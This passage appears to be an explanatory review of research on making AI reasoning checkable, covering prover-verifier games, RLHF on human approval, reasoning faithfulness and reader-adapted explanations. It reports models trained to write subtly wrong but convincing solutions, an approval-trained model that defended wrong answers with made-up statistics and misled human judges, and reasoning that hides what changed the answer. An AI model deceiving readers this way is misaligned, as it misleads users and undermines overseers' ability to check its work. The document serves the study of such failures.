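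Ideally, the helpful prover would write only correct solutions, and the verifier would accept all of them and reject every wrong solution that a similar model could write. Without the sneaky role, the verifier might learn to trust a confident style, and the prover could learn to imitate it.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
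2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning, in both roles, to convince that verifier.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original state.

The prover writes several solutions to each problem in each role. A solution whose score is above the group's average earns the difference if it fits the role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1. Suppose the verifier gives three solutions scores of 4, 3 and −1, so that the average is 2:

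| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover is penalized for the third solution even though it is correct, because it didn't convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

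The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly made Shawna 9, but then claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in the later solution is right, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the solution with the question.

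### How well people could check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The solutions came from the initial model, the model trained only for correctness, and the helpful prover after different rounds. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, and the study collected 15,983 judgements.

According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the correctness-only model as when judging those from the initial model. By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to check as the initial model's, and its answers were much more accurate. However, its accuracy had risen only half as much as with correctness-only training, a shortfall researchers call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*,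 Kim and Lee (2026) put the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model, which would put the initial model at about 40%.

Writing for a small model also made the solutions easier for people to check, even though no people took part in the training. There is less evidence that people found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge. That result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or fatigue may have affected it.

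The method also needs a verifier of the right size. Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier was trained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. The researchers tested only grade-school math, where every training problem had a known answer and most solutions follow a standard form.

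### Reducing the cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the loss of accuracy might arise because the model works out the answer in the same text that it presents to the reader. They proposed letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn the result into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee tried this with a solver and a translator, both based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The solver learned only to get answers right. The translator then learned to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them, while keeping the answer the same. As before, a sneaky version tried to fool the verifier. These are the results on 1,024 math problems:

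| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as Kirchner and colleagues did | 22.3% |

The loss in accuracy disappeared because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The single prover's low score may exaggerate the original loss because, as Kim and Lee point out, the prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test the translated solutions on people, so it isn't known whether these solutions are easier to check.

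The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator then had to justify a wrong answer. In their mathematical proof, Kim and Lee describe the translator in these cases as trying to trick the verifier, as the sneaky one does. Their training reward falls as a justification of a wrong answer becomes more convincing, but a below-average score from the verifier lowers the reward even more. Training therefore gives the translator no incentive to write a plainly weak justification that would warn the reader.

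A single model can also learn to show its work without becoming less accurate. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 reasoning tasks. To test whether its written reasoning was clear enough to determine an answer, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and had GPT-4o mini solve the problem twice, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

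When training rewarded only right answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. Adding the sufficiency score to the reward raised sufficiency and left accuracy about the same. The model could have raised its score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gain remained when the researchers removed any restatement of the question.

On eight tasks where the reasoning was especially poor, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of solutions, compared with about 30% without any. Clarity and accuracy both improved, but o3-mini was the stronger model, so its solutions may have taught better methods as well as better presentation.

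Larger models don't show a simple trade-off either. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two much weaker models parts of the reasoning of 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help slightly less (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped, while Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The test used only problems that all the large models had solved, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning would help anyone notice a mistake.

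### Training on people's approval

A developer could instead ask people whether they find an answer convincing and reward the model when they do. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested how this affects people's ability to detect errors. They used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, they gave the model the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose one and wrote an argument for it.

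The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate existing answers and arguments. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. One predicted whether people would accept an argument of this kind, and the other predicted preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' responses.

To compare the model before and after this training, 35 experienced readers judged its answers to 250 questions. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage, had three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a correct judgement or $1.50 for a wrong one. They didn't know which version of the model had written each answer.

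| Reward model | Judgement errors before | Judgement errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second, but accuracy barely improved. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two options, though the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

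The trained model got better at defending wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes argued for one option and ended up supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. Readers in Si and colleagues' study relied on the same kind of contradiction to catch ChatGPT's errors. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more relevant. In one case, the model used made-up statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the person judging it cited them as a reason to agree.

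The people in the study had three minutes with a passage that would take most people around fifteen minutes to read. They used all of that time and might have caught more errors with more. The study therefore applies best to readers who can check only part of the evidence, as is often the case for users of a question-answering system.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version that earned a reward only for choosing the right option. Its accuracy improved, and it misled people much less than the versions trained for approval. But its arguments were generally unconvincing, and people often chose "not sure".

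In Wen and colleagues' approval training, a wrong answer could earn a high reward if it was argued persuasively. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover lost reward for persuasive wrong answers, and their verifier also learned from deceptive answers from previous rounds.

### Rewarding explanations that help readers decide

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewarded explanations for leading readers to the right judgement. In the main task, readers decided whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The model left the verdict to them and wrote a few tips on what to notice, such as "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" in a post about being both excited and nervous about a new job.

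The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw posts with tips from three commercial models. Only 51.3% of the decisions were right, about what guessing would achieve. Shu and colleagues used this data to train a predictor of readers' decisions, then trained Qwen 3.6 with GRPO to write better tips. Apart from small penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model, the reward was:

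reward = log(predicted probability that a reader decides correctly)

The logarithm gives the most weight to the least helpful tips. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12.

In the final experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,277 people to receive different kinds of tips or none. People were right 63.8% of the time with the new tips and 50.2% without any. The researchers also trained models on people's preferences between explanations, on the accuracy of the model's own verdicts, and on decisions by an AI posing as a reader. With tips from these models, people were right no more than 55.2% of the time. On AI-written posts, tips from models trained on people's preferences were no better than none.

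Some of the gain may come from tips that hint at the verdict. On AI-written posts, 81.4% of the new tips pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with under 40% for every other method. A reader could follow such a hint without learning to judge the post, much as FeedbackQA's readers could copy a verdict from an explanation. Shu and colleagues didn't test giving readers a verdict without tips. When Qwen judged the posts using the original tips, it was right 76.4% of the time, so simply telling people its verdict might have helped them more.

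The method also worked for deciding whether a speaker in the US Congress was a Democrat or a Republican, where accuracy rose from 50.7% without tips to 61.7% with them. The model did not have to justify an answer of its own in either task. If a developer used this reward for question answering, the reward would favor explanations that lead readers to reject the model's answer when it is wrong. None of the experiments here tests whether a model can learn to write such explanations.

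### Reasons that had no effect on the answer

A legible solution lets people check whether the answer is correct, but Kirchner and colleagues point out that it needn't show how the model reasoned.

Yu and colleagues measured whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer. They cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. At each point, they compared the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full reasoning. The average difference measures the reasoning's causal importance. If the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.95 after one word of reasoning and the same probability at the end, the score is close to zero.

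When Yu and colleagues rewarded only right answers, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where both causal importance and sufficiency were low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. Someone reading the reasoning couldn't have known that the model hardly used it, so their approval wouldn't show whether the reasoning was faithful. When the reward also included causal importance, causal importance rose and accuracy didn't fall.

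A model's reasoning can affect its answer and still omit something else that influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular option. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the other cases, a reader could find the reasoning convincing without knowing that the hint had changed the answer.

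Training can make simpler explanations more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to explain their text classifications by listing, removing or editing one word of the text. The share of faithful explanations rose, and the models classified texts about as well as before. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labeled by sentiment, the improvement carried over to explanations that used several words. A paragraph of argument is much harder to test than a one-word explanation, which is easy to test by changing the word.

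### Explanations for different readers

A good explanation also has to suit its reader. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) compiled 13,392 "why" questions and had language models answer them for readers with an elementary, high school or graduate education. For example, a high school student who asks why the sky is blue may want to know that sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules, while a physics graduate may prefer to read that the scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of the wavelength.

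In one study, people acting as educators guessed whether each explanation was for elementary, high school or graduate readers. Their guesses matched the intended level for only about half of GPT-4's explanations, which covered 400 of the questions; random guessing would match a third. They took most of GPT-4's explanations to be for high school students. The researchers also picked explanations from websites for 40 of the questions, and the guesses matched for 79% of those. The better match is unsurprising, because the researchers chose sources to suit each level, using research papers for graduates and, for elementary readers, a forum for simple explanations.

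In a second study, people judged how well explanations suited their own needs, based on whether they learned something new and could connect it to what they already knew. They rated GPT-4's explanations about 20% less suitable than the ones from websites. The difference was largest for readers with a high school or graduate education. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and newer ones may adapt better.

These differences also matter when readers' decisions provide the reward. Shu and colleagues identified their volunteers only by an anonymous browser token, and they gave their predictor the post and the tips but no information about the reader. It could therefore learn what helps readers on average, but not which tips would help a particular person.
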